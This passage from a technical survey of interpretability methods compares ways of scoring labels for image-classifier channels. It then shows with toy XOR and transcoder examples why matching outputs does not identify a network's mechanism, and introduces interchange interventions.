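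Here P(c_i | x) is the probability that concept c_i is present in the image. It comes either from the data set's labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image. The weights come from a regression fitted to the channel's average activation in each image, over the whole range of activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A second search then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept no longer helps enough. For example, with the invented label "3 × snow + 1 × dog", the predicted activation would be about 3 for a ski slope, about 1 for a dog indoors and about 0 for a kitchen.

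Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on images that they hadn't used for fitting. The first score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The second, the ablation score, compares outputs. It replaces the channel's activation with the predicted one, after rescaling, and measures how much the loss L changes, relative to the change from using the channel's mean:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x |L_{\text{predicted}}(x) - L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\text{mean}}(x) - L(x)|}$$

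A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the mean for every image scores 0. The comparison includes two other labelling methods. MILAN is a trained captioning model that describes a channel's 15 strongest images, and CLIP-Dissect matches the strongest images to a list of words.

| Label | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Correlation, ResNet-18 | Ablation score, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.014 |
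| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, data-set labels | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.073 |

The weighted sums are clearly better, but the ablation scores are still very low. With the best labels, replacing a channel by its prediction causes 93% as much error as replacing it by a constant. This is largely explained by the correlation of 0.38, since a prediction with correlation r leaves errors √(1 − r²) times as large as the spread of the activations, or 0.93 times as large when r = 0.38. If errors in the loss grow in proportion to these errors, the ablation score should be about 0.07, close to the measured value. By the same arithmetic, a label would need a correlation of 0.87 to reach an ablation score of 0.5.

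The judge was also a SigLIP model, though not the one that helped write the labels. Related models may make the same errors, so Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with a judge from another family of models. The SigLIP labels still scored highest.

### Scoring with generated images

Free-text labels raise a practical difficulty, since there may be no collection of photographs with labels for "weathered wooden planks". Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, make the images instead. They give the label to an image generator, run the resulting pictures through the network, and compare the channel's activations with those for a control set of ordinary photographs. If b₁ to b_m are the average activations for the generated pictures and a₁ to a_n those for the photographs, the two scores are

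$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} [\,a_i < b_j\,] \qquad\qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{\text{sd}(a)}$$

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the channel more than a randomly chosen photograph, so 0.5 is chance level. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the difference between the channel's average activations for generated pictures and for photographs, measured in standard deviations.

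To check the scores, Kopf and colleagues used units in the output layer, whose correct labels are the class names. Correct labels had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 and random ones 0.44 to 0.49. They then scored labels for the last feature map of a ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect's labels had an AUC of 0.95 and MILAN's 0.44. MILAN often writes labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. INVERT's labels had an AUC of 0.96, but INVERT picks the data-set label with the best AUC, the same score used to judge it. Scores were generally lower for earlier layers.

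CLIP-Dissect's labels for the last layer of a ResNet-50 have an AUC of 0.95 here but a correlation of 0.19 in the test by Oikarinen and Weng. A high AUC requires only that pictures of the labelled concept activate the channel more than ordinary photographs do. Suppose a channel responds equally to all birds, and 5% of the control photographs show birds. Pictures of flamingos activate it more than all the photographs without birds and, on average, half of those with birds. The label "flamingo" therefore has an AUC of 0.975, the same as the correct label, "bird". Comparing labels with random ones does not reveal this weakness, because random labels are too obviously wrong.

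### Corrupting the labels on purpose

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) designed sanity checks for labels that are nearly right in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. One example is a channel that responds to pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label, and precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the channel.

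| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the correct label for a channel is "pet", the label "animal" is too general but has the same recall, and "dog" is too specific but has the same precision. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for both of the other labels.

Two general tests of a measure start from the correct label for a channel, written as a list with a 1 for every image that shows the concept and a 0 for every other image. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test changes random 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has about doubled, which imitates a label that is too general. A sound measure should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues count a decrease if the score, scaled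 to run from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.001. To pass, a measure must fall for more than 90% of channels in both tests, on real networks as well as on simulated channels that match their concept perfectly.

They tested 18 measures on vision and language models. For twelve of these measures, the table gives the averages over eight settings with real networks:

| Measure | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are extra | Passes |
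|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC, predicting the channel from the concept | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Correlation, half of the images from the strongest | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
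| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images and a channel responds to exactly those ten. Removing five of the ten labels lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.9995, which is too small a change to count, but it halves the IoU. Random corruption may seem artificial, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories instead of random additions and got essentially the same results.

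In an earlier study, raters accepted 71% of Bau and colleagues' labels for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, compared with 91% of labels written by people. But the raters saw only the patches with the strongest activations, so the study measured recall and couldn't detect labels that were too general. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) correct this in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* by using people's ratings to estimate how well a label fits across all inputs.

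CoSy's problem is harder to fix. A generated picture of a flamingo comes with the label "flamingo", but nobody has checked which control photographs also show flamingos. Because so many labels are missing, the only measures available are ones that fail the missing-labels test.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. IoU passes, but Network Dissection applies it only to the top 0.5% of activations, so a label can score well while the dogs of channel 136 go undetected. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how reliably each measure scored correct labels above incorrect ones, using channels whose correct labels they knew. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1. IoU and the F1 score reached 0.81, MAD 0.70 and recall 0.67.

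### Labels written by language models

Recent methods use a language model to write the labels. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4o the images that best represent a channel of VGG-16 and has it name what they have in common, then explain how that pattern appears in a new photograph. Twenty-one volunteers rated the results for eight photographs. They agreed in 78% of cases that the label described the representative images, but in only 61% that it identified the highlighted areas of the new photograph.

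The drop suggests that some labels don't carry over to new images, and the written explanations can hide this. One channel, labeled "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", responded to the French fries in a photograph of a cheeseburger. GPT-4o's instructions allow it to count a shared visual feature as a match, so the explanation presents the fries as another example of the pattern instead of evidence against the word "wooden". Kůr and colleagues didn't test whether the labels predict activations.

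*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) revises a channel's label over ten rounds. In each round, a language model receives the concepts tried so far with their scores and proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of the new concept, and the channel's mean activation on them is the concept's score. In one case, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". A final step proposed the broader "table-based exercise", which scored lower. This is to be expected, because the score never penalises a label for being too narrow.

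For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE's labels have an AUC of 0.97 in CoSy, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC and MAD don't pass all the sanity checks, and that LINE and CoSy use the same image generator. When they gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above the competitors'. Because of these limitations, they also report the correlation over all images. LINE again scores higher than CLIP-Dissect, but both correlations are low, at about 0.08 and 0.03. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variance in a channel's activations.

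CLIP-Dissect's 0.03 is also far below the 0.19 that Oikarinen and Weng measured for the same kind of network. The two works predict activations from labels in different ways, which probably explains much of the gap, so only comparisons within each work are reliable.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited photographs to remove the labelled object. Removing the volcano or the steam train reduced the matching channel's activation almost to zero. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the edit was meant to change only the object. But the editing model sometimes left the object in place or added artefacts, so a failed test could result from either a wrong label or a bad edit.

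### What a correct label leaves open

A label can predict a channel's activations perfectly without showing how the channel computes them. A "wheel" channel might combine arcs and spokes found by earlier channels, or it might respond to any dark, round patch under a car. If every such patch in the test photographs is a wheel, both versions have the same IoU and correlation. Distinguishing them requires images that contain only one of the two patterns, or the weights, which researchers have used to rebuild curve detectors by hand.

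The label also doesn't show whether the head uses the channel. If the head gives the channel a weight near zero for every class, "wheel" may describe it perfectly even though it has almost no effect on the output. Mu and Andreas found that the network tends to be more accurate when channels with a high IoU are active, with a correlation of 0.31, but this may be because scenes full of objects that people have names for are easier to classify. Removing the channel tests more directly whether the head uses it.

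Channel labels can even change greatly while the network's outputs stay the same. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those channels, using a rotation that the next layer could undo exactly. The class scores were therefore the same for every image, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

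## Why matching outputs does not identify the mechanism

A test that compares only outputs can't tell Bau and colleagues' rotated version of AlexNet from the original.

If any explanation gives the network's output on every image in the test set, the match rules out only those explanations that would have given a different output on at least one of the images. Some of the remaining explanations may describe quite different computations. Researchers use the term non-identifiability for cases where several incompatible explanations pass the same test equally well.

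A complete and correct account of the mechanism would reproduce the outputs, so a mismatch shows that something is wrong or missing, either in the explanation or in the surrogate that runs it. Output fidelity is necessary but not sufficient for a correct account of the mechanism.

### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Sorting algorithms are a standard example of different computations that produce the same result. Bubble sort swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, so its first swap turns the list 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1. Selection sort starts by swapping the smallest number into first place, which gives 1, 2, 3. Both produce the same sorted list for every input, so only the intermediate states show which one is running.

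Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the network, which is what output fidelity measures. It has explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the network's internal steps. Explanatory faithfulness is close to mechanistic faithfulness but adds a formal criterion that, over some range of inputs D, the explanation's values for each layer should closely match the network's activations at that layer.

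By this criterion, an explanation of bubble sort that describes selection sort fails after one swap. But the criterion compares only values, and only on inputs in D. Elsewhere, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the explanation's causal structure to match the network's at every stage. An explanation can match the network's values on D without matching its causal structure, as a single-layer example below will show.

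### Two circuits for one small network

The logic function XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are at least two natural ways to build it from simpler gates:

- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)
- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

An invented network can contain both. It has four hidden units, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, the same operation that most convolutional layers apply to their results:

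$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a), \quad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \quad u_4 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1 + u_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_3 - 2u_4)$$

The network outputs 1 if the score y is above 0.25. We call u₁ and u₂ the difference circuit, because they respond when one input exceeds the other, and u₃ and u₄ the sum circuit. The last three columns give y from each circuit alone and from the whole network.

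| a, b | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | u₄ | Difference circuit | Sum circuit | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each circuit gives the network's answer on all four inputs, so each has a class agreement of 100%. Someone who found the difference circuit would report that the network detects an input that is on while the other is off. Someone who found the sum circuit would report that the network detects whether any input is on and then corrects for the case where both are. A stricter distance can't distinguish the circuits because their scores are identical, and simplicity can't either because each has two units. The network runs both circuits and adds their results, so either report would leave out half of the mechanism.

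The four units form 15 non-empty groups, and six of them classify every input correctly: the two circuits, three of the four groups of three units, and the full network. The gate that combines u₁ and u₂ is also ambiguous and could be either OR or XOR. These gates differ only when both inputs are 1, and u₁ and u₂ are never active together on these inputs.

Testing other inputs separates the circuits, but which one gives the right answer depends on the input. At a = b = 0.5, the network's score is 0.5, the sum circuit's is 0.5 and the difference circuit's is 0, so only the sum circuit gives the right answer. At a = 0 and b = 10, the network's score is 1, the difference circuit's is 5 and the sum circuit's is −4, so only the difference circuit does. A researcher who had tested just one of these inputs would have concluded that one circuit was clearly better.

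### Searching every candidate

This example has redundancy built in by hand, so it can't show whether trained networks are equally ambiguous. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues trained fully connected networks, small enough for an exhaustive search, on Boolean functions such as XOR. They enumerated the possible explanations in terms of logic gates and checked each against the criteria researchers commonly use.

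Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call the two usual routes to such an explanation bottom-up and top-down. Bottom-up work isolates a circuit, a part of the network that is enough to produce the behaviour, then works out what it computes. Top-down work starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for a place in the network where the activations follow it. Méloux and colleagues found that neither route leads to a single answer. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, a single circuit fitted several combinations of gates, several algorithms lined up with the same activations, and a single algorithm could be located in different parts of the network. Some of these tests use the network's internal activations, so the problem isn't confined to output fidelity.

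Researchers returned to XOR in 2026 to test whether a wider range of inputs would identify a single circuit. Their main network had two hidden layers of two units each. They added random noise to the inputs during training, which usually makes a network behave more regularly between the training points. Several circuits again gave the correct output on all four standard inputs. Many of these circuits were not contained in one another, and some had the same number of connections but different layouts, so choosing the smallest circuit did not leave only one.

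They then compared the leading candidate circuits on noisy inputs. All the circuits began to disagree with the network, but the top two disagreed with it about equally. One followed the network's score more closely near the input (0, 0), while the other predicted the same class as the network more often. Inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10), did not distinguish the two either.

Training the network without noise made the candidate circuits easier to tell apart, but they were no easier to rank, because one withstood noise better and another did better on inputs outside the training range. Under some noise, a circuit gave the correct XOR answer more often than the full network did. This lowers the circuit's fidelity, because it isn't reproducing the network's mistakes.

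This evidence comes from toy networks, so it may tell us only a limited amount about image classifiers. The networks' small size makes an exhaustive search possible, but it also limits the number of alternatives. A layer with 2,048 channels has 2²⁰⁴⁸ − 1 non-empty groups of channels, a number with 617 digits. A large network also has richer outputs and far more varied inputs, which rule out more candidates than four rows of a truth table can. Nobody can run an exhaustive search at that scale, so it is unknown which effect is larger. The toy networks do show that a perfect score doesn't prove an explanation is unique, even when the task is fully understood and every alternative has been checked.

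### A transcoder that memorises

A circuit consists of some of the parts the network already has. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input using few active features, replaces the layer with new parts, so its mechanism can differ more from the original.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underrated how much changed when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder's features describe activations, so they may be inconvenient for understanding the computation, but they don't misstate it. A transcoder is meant to show how a layer computes its output from its input. It can have features that are easy to interpret and low squared error on ordinary data, yet compute the output differently from the layer. Their outputs may then differ on unusual inputs, where an explanation would be most useful.

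To show this, Olah chose a layer whose mechanism is completely known. It returns the absolute value of every number in its input, which takes two ReLU units per coordinate:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Most coordinates of each training input are 0, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. Trained on such data, the transcoder finds almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input appear again and again:

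$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$$

When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature for p alone, of the form p · ReLU(λ p·x − b), where λ and b are learned numbers. This feature activates on p and outputs p. The layer has no such unit and processes p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised p even though the layer it was meant to explain had not.

The sparsity penalty causes this. The correct solution needs three active features at p, one for each coordinate that is 1, while the memorised feature can produce the output alone. Olah found that the effect depends on the product of how often the input repeats and how strongly training penalises active features. When both are high enough, the features for the three coordinates also change so that they are inactive at p, and only the memorised feature produces the output there.

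Setting λ = 1 and b = 2 makes the arithmetic easy. At p, the dot product p·x is 3, the ReLU returns 1, and the feature outputs exactly p, which is the correct answer. The table compares the first three coordinates of its output with the layer's as one input coordinate falls:

| Input | Layer's output | Memorised feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
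| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The feature matches the layer's outputs at p but explains them incorrectly. It makes all three outputs rise and fall together, although each output in the layer depends on its own input.

Ordinary test data would rarely expose the memorised feature. The feature is active only when the first three coordinates add up to more than 2, which requires all three to be nonzero. If each coordinate is nonzero one time in ten, the feature is active on about one ordinary input in 48,000. If the test set also contained the training data's repeated input, p, the feature would improve the score, because it would produce a perfect match every time p appeared.

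### Comparing derivatives as well as outputs

The table suggests a better test. Instead of asking only whether the outputs match at p, one can ask how they respond to a small change in each input coordinate. The Jacobian is the grid of these responses, with a row for every output and a column for every input. For the first three coordinates at p, the layer and the memorised feature have

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

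The six 1s off the diagonal are the false dependencies. For example, the 1 in the first row and second column means that raising the second input would raise the first output.

One reason to compare Jacobians instead of weights is that two layers can have different weights but work in the same way, for instance if their units are in a different order, or if one layer doubles a unit's input weights and halves its output weights. In a ReLU layer, every active unit adds the product of its output and input weights to the Jacobian, and neither change affects that sum. How the Jacobian changes from input to input also shows which units are active together.

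Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the transcoder's training that is the sum of the squared differences between the two grids. For the memorised feature above, this sum is 6. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would be very expensive, so the penalty uses random vectors v:

$$\lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\text{layer}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v \rVert^2$$

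The two sides are equal if the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the example, multiplying the difference between the grids by v gives (v₂ + v₃, v₁ + v₃, v₁ + v₂). Each entry has an expected square of 2, so the three expected squares again add up to 6. Multiplying a Jacobian by one vector takes little more computation than running the layer, so training can use a few random vectors per input.

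In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature. The features for the three affected coordinates still came out slightly distorted. Olah also sees ways in which the method could fail:

- A transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. They would correct the Jacobian while adding little to the output or to a sparsity penalty based on the size of activations. A penalty closer to a plain count of active features makes this harder.
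- Real networks probably store more features than they have units, so each unit takes part in several features. This blurs the layer's own Jacobian, and a transcoder that matched it perfectly would be copying the blur.

The note is very preliminary, and Olah asks readers to treat it like a few minutes of early results from a colleague at a lab meeting. It still shows that an accurate transcoder can have the wrong mechanism, since one clear example is enough and the algebra is easy to check. The evidence that Jacobian matching works is much weaker, because it comes from a single layer with a known answer.

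Jacobian matching also cannot, even in principle, distinguish two computations that give the same output throughout a region, because their Jacobians there are identical whatever their internal steps. It is still a comparison of outputs, though a stricter one that also covers the immediate surroundings of every test input. This may be nearly enough for a single layer, which has no intermediate steps to get wrong, but across several layers, two different algorithms for the same function would both pass the test.

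### Does matching every layer settle the question?

One reply is that researchers can also require an explanation to predict the activations at every layer in turn, which far fewer wrong mechanisms could do. Olah makes this argument for transcoders, each of which predicts the network's true activations after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, a sorting algorithm that had to match another's memory after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm. In the invented XOR network, both circuits would fail this test, because neither predicts the two hidden units it leaves out.

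Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop this reply using the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that successful theories are probably close to the truth because their success would otherwise be a miracle. They first apply it to neural networks, arguing that networks predict new data remarkably well and so probably contain real structure for an explanation to describe. They then apply it to the explanations themselves. When an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations carry information that the network demonstrably uses, they argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong. They also hold that the idealised explanation of a network's behaviour is unique.

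The argument's weak point is its appeal to coincidence. Training adjusts a transcoder until its predictions match the layer, so the match needs no luck. The memorised feature had the right output at p for the same reason. The argument is more convincing when an explanation predicts activations it was not fitted to, such as those on a new kind of image or after a change inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar concession about statistical tests of circuits, where they suspect the usual thresholds are much too lenient to establish explanatory faithfulness.

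Their claim of uniqueness seems to contradict Méloux and colleagues, but part of the conflict comes from describing the network at different levels of detail. Every network has one complete account of how it computes each output, which is the record of all the multiplications and additions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and point out that it is neither concise nor illuminating. The competing circuits in the XOR network are summaries of that record, and each leaves out different details. A network can therefore have a definite mechanism even when many short descriptions fit it equally well. The toy experiments make it harder to assume that one of those descriptions is better than the rest by a standard independent of the reader's preferences, but the question remains open.

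### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Sun and Toneva avoid part of the problem by asking an easier question, which is whether two networks work in the same way, without having to identify how they work. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all of those networks, so their algorithm, Congruity, estimates the answer from samples.

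1. For each of the two networks, make a variant by changing only components that play no part in the behaviour. The variant should still work in the same way as the original.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal activations into another's. A network whose channels had merely been rotated, like Bau and colleagues' AlexNet, would count as the same.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
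4. Repeat with new variants. If the networks are closer to their own variants only half of the time, nothing distinguishes them and the score is 1. If they always are, the score is 0.

The main test used Transformers, the type of network behind language models, and a task with a known set of solutions. Each network takes ten numbers and outputs whether they are the numbers from 1 to 10 in some order. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions by hand. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They converted each solution into 100 networks with different architectures and weights. All 600 were right at least 96% of the time, so it is very hard to tell from a network's outputs which solution it uses.

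Similarity scores computed from the networks' activations were high for networks built from the same solution. They averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for the same language task. On that task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families.

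These results support the reply that looking inside a network narrows the possibilities. But a high score doesn't show what the shared mechanism is, so it can't confirm that an explanation of either network is correct. Making the variants also requires knowing which components are irrelevant. For the language task, Sun and Toneva used published circuits to identify them, and if several circuits fit a network equally well, the choice between them could affect the score.

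### When more than one explanation will do

Whether it matters that several explanations match a classifier's outputs depends on what the explanation is for. If every zebra the classifier will ever be given stands on savannah, an explanation based on stripes and one based on grass can both be used to predict its outputs. But predicting its outputs for zebras in a zoo requires the right explanation. So does repairing the classifier, because removing its response to grass will do nothing if it never relied on grass.

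Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a good explanation depends partly on its purpose. A rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a network, while a guarantee about its behaviour requires a much more precise one. This means there need not be a single best explanation, but it doesn't make a high fidelity score any more informative about mechanism. Anyone who chooses an explanation for a purpose still has to test it on the cases that purpose involves.

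Two different explanations can also both be correct. Olah distinguishes unfaithful explanations from those that are merely less simple than they could be. For example, a network may represent the orientation of a curve on a continuous scale, which one explanation divides into eight curve detectors and another into sixteen. Both can describe the same mechanism correctly, at different resolutions. The less simple explanation takes more work to understand, whereas an explanation with the wrong mechanism leads the reader to false predictions.

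### What carries over to convolutional layers

None of these experiments used a convolutional layer. The logical point still applies, because a convolutional layer with 1×1 filters runs the same small fully connected network at every position. If two of its input channels held a and b, four such filters could compute u₁ to u₄ at each position, and both XOR circuits would fit wherever the two channels are 0 or 1.

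Concept directions have a non-identifiability of their own. When ICE rebuilds a feature map, different pairs of concept scores and directions can have the same product. Suppose an explanation uses two directions, P₁ for fur and P₂ for stripes, with scores s₁ and s₂. The sum can also be written as

$$s_1 P_1 + s_2 P_2 = (s_1 - s_2)\,P_1 + s_2\,(P_1 + P_2)$$

The right-hand side uses the directions "plain fur" and "striped fur". Say that the average scores for a photograph are 2 for fur and 1 for stripes, and that each unit adds 1 and 4 points to the zebra score. These are the two explanations:

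| Explanation | Concept | Average score | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and stripes | Fur | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | Stripes | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Plain and striped fur | Plain fur | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Striped fur | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Both explanations add 6 points to the zebra score and rebuild exactly the same feature map for every photograph, so no measure that compares rebuilt activations or the resulting outputs can rank one above the other. But they suggest different answers to questions such as whether the network would classify a striped blanket as a zebra.

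The constraints of the factorisation remove some of this freedom. Non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative scores, so the second explanation is possible only if the fur score is at least as high as the stripe score at every position. A single photograph of a striped blanket in the data could rule it out. Principal component analysis normally returns one answer because it requires the directions to be at right angles and orders them by variance. These requirements are conventions, so getting a unique answer is not evidence that the network uses those directions.

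The structure of convolutional networks makes the mechanism easier to identify in some respects. Each image tests a layer at many positions, so even a modest collection of photographs covers far more combinations of channel values than a truth table does. At the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, the head's computation is simple and fully known, so the only ambiguities are how to divide the feature map into concepts and how the earlier layers produced it.

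Convolutional layers may be worse off in another respect. Olah's memorised feature needed a repeated input and a sparsity penalty, and photographs contain plenty of repetition. White backgrounds, black borders and clear skies produce nearly the same activations at thousands of positions. A transcoder for a convolutional layer could use fewer active features by memorising these patches, just as the toy transcoder memorised p. This has not been tested in practice, but it would be easy to check by comparing the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder on the most common patches, or by looking for features that are active only on near-identical patches.

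## Testing the mechanism by intervening inside the network

The two XOR circuits in the invented network give the same output on every standard input, but they explain the hidden units differently. Researchers can test these explanations by changing a hidden value while the network is running, because each explanation implies a particular output after the change. An explanation that gives the right outputs on standard inputs through the wrong mechanism will usually be wrong about some of the outputs after such changes.

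### An interchange intervention step by step

Removing a channel is one way to change a hidden value, but it leaves researchers to choose a neutral value. An interchange intervention instead takes the new value from another input. The network processes a base input, and some of its internal values come from a source input. Here is a test of the claim that the XOR network works by its difference circuit alone, so that it outputs 1 exactly when u₁ or u₂ is active:

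1. Run the network on the source input (0, 0) and record the two units. Both are 0.
2. Take (1, 0) as the base input and work out what the explanation predicts if u₁ and u₂ have the recorded values. Neither is active, so it predicts 0.
3. Run the network on the base input, overwrite u₁ and u₂ with the recorded values, and let the network finish. The other two units keep their values from the base input, u₃ = 1 and u₄ = 0. The score is therefore ½(0 + 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.25, and the network outputs 1.
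4. Compare the two. The explanation predicted 0, so it fails on this pair.

Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source. After the swap, the network outputs 1 if the base or the source has exactly one 1, but the explanation predicts 1 only if the source does. They disagree on four pairs, so the explanation is right on 75% of the swaps, although its class agreement is 100%. The explanation based on the sum circuit is also right on 75% when the swap replaces u₃ and u₄. Only the explanation that includes both circuits predicts every swap correctly, because either circuit is enough to produce a 1.

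### Interchange intervention accuracy and causal abstraction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turn this comparison into a score. They write the explanation as a small causal model A, whose variables each depend on earlier ones. An alignment Π assigns a part of the network N to a variable V. Over a set of inputs X, the interchange intervention accuracy is

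$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b \in X} \sum_{s \in X} \big[\, A_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b) \,\big]$$

The subscript V ← s means that the model runs on the base input b with V set to the value it has on the source input s. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the accuracy is 1 over all pairs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching interventions on the two always have the same effect. Some pairs use the same input as base and source, so the intervention changes nothing, and a perfect score therefore also implies perfect class agreement. Ten thousand images make 100 million pairs, so in practice researchers test a random sample.

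A small example shows what the score can detect. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computes whether two inputs, a and b, are both 1. Its hidden units are h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b and h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b, and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sums for the four possible input pairs are 0, 0.5, 0.55 and 1.05, so every output is correct. The explanation being tested is that h₁ carries a, h₂ carries b, and the output combines them.

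When the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and h₁ is swapped, the explanation predicts "true", because a is now 1 and b is still 1. But the network adds 0.45 and 0.5 and outputs "false". Each hidden unit also carries a little of the other input, and the sum can't pass the threshold without those small amounts. Six of the 32 swaps over both hidden units fail, for an accuracy of 81.25%. This is only slightly better than the 75% that a network would score by always outputting "false", since only eight of the swaps should produce "true", and the network gets just two of those right.

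No input produces the combination of 0.45 and 0.5. Kumar and Ahuja object to removal tests because the head may receive something it never received in training, and the same objection applies to swaps, which can combine values from real inputs in new ways. An explanation that claims two parts of the network work independently should hold for any combination of their values. But if an explanation claims only to describe the network on ordinary inputs, its failure on a combination that no input produces is weaker evidence against it.

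### Pointers among handwritten digits

Geiger and colleagues also used a convolutional network, a ResNet-18, for a task called MNIST pointer-value retrieval. Each image contains four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer that determines which of the other three is the answer. A pointer of 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right.

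The causal model has one variable for each digit, and its output is the digit that the pointer selects. To align the model with the network, Geiger and colleagues divided the feature map after the first pooling step into four quadrants, one for each digit. Suppose the pointer is 5, which selects the bottom-left digit, and that digit is 8. Replacing the bottom-left quadrant with one from an image that has a 2 there should change the answer from 8 to 2. If the pointer is 1, the same swap should not change the answer.

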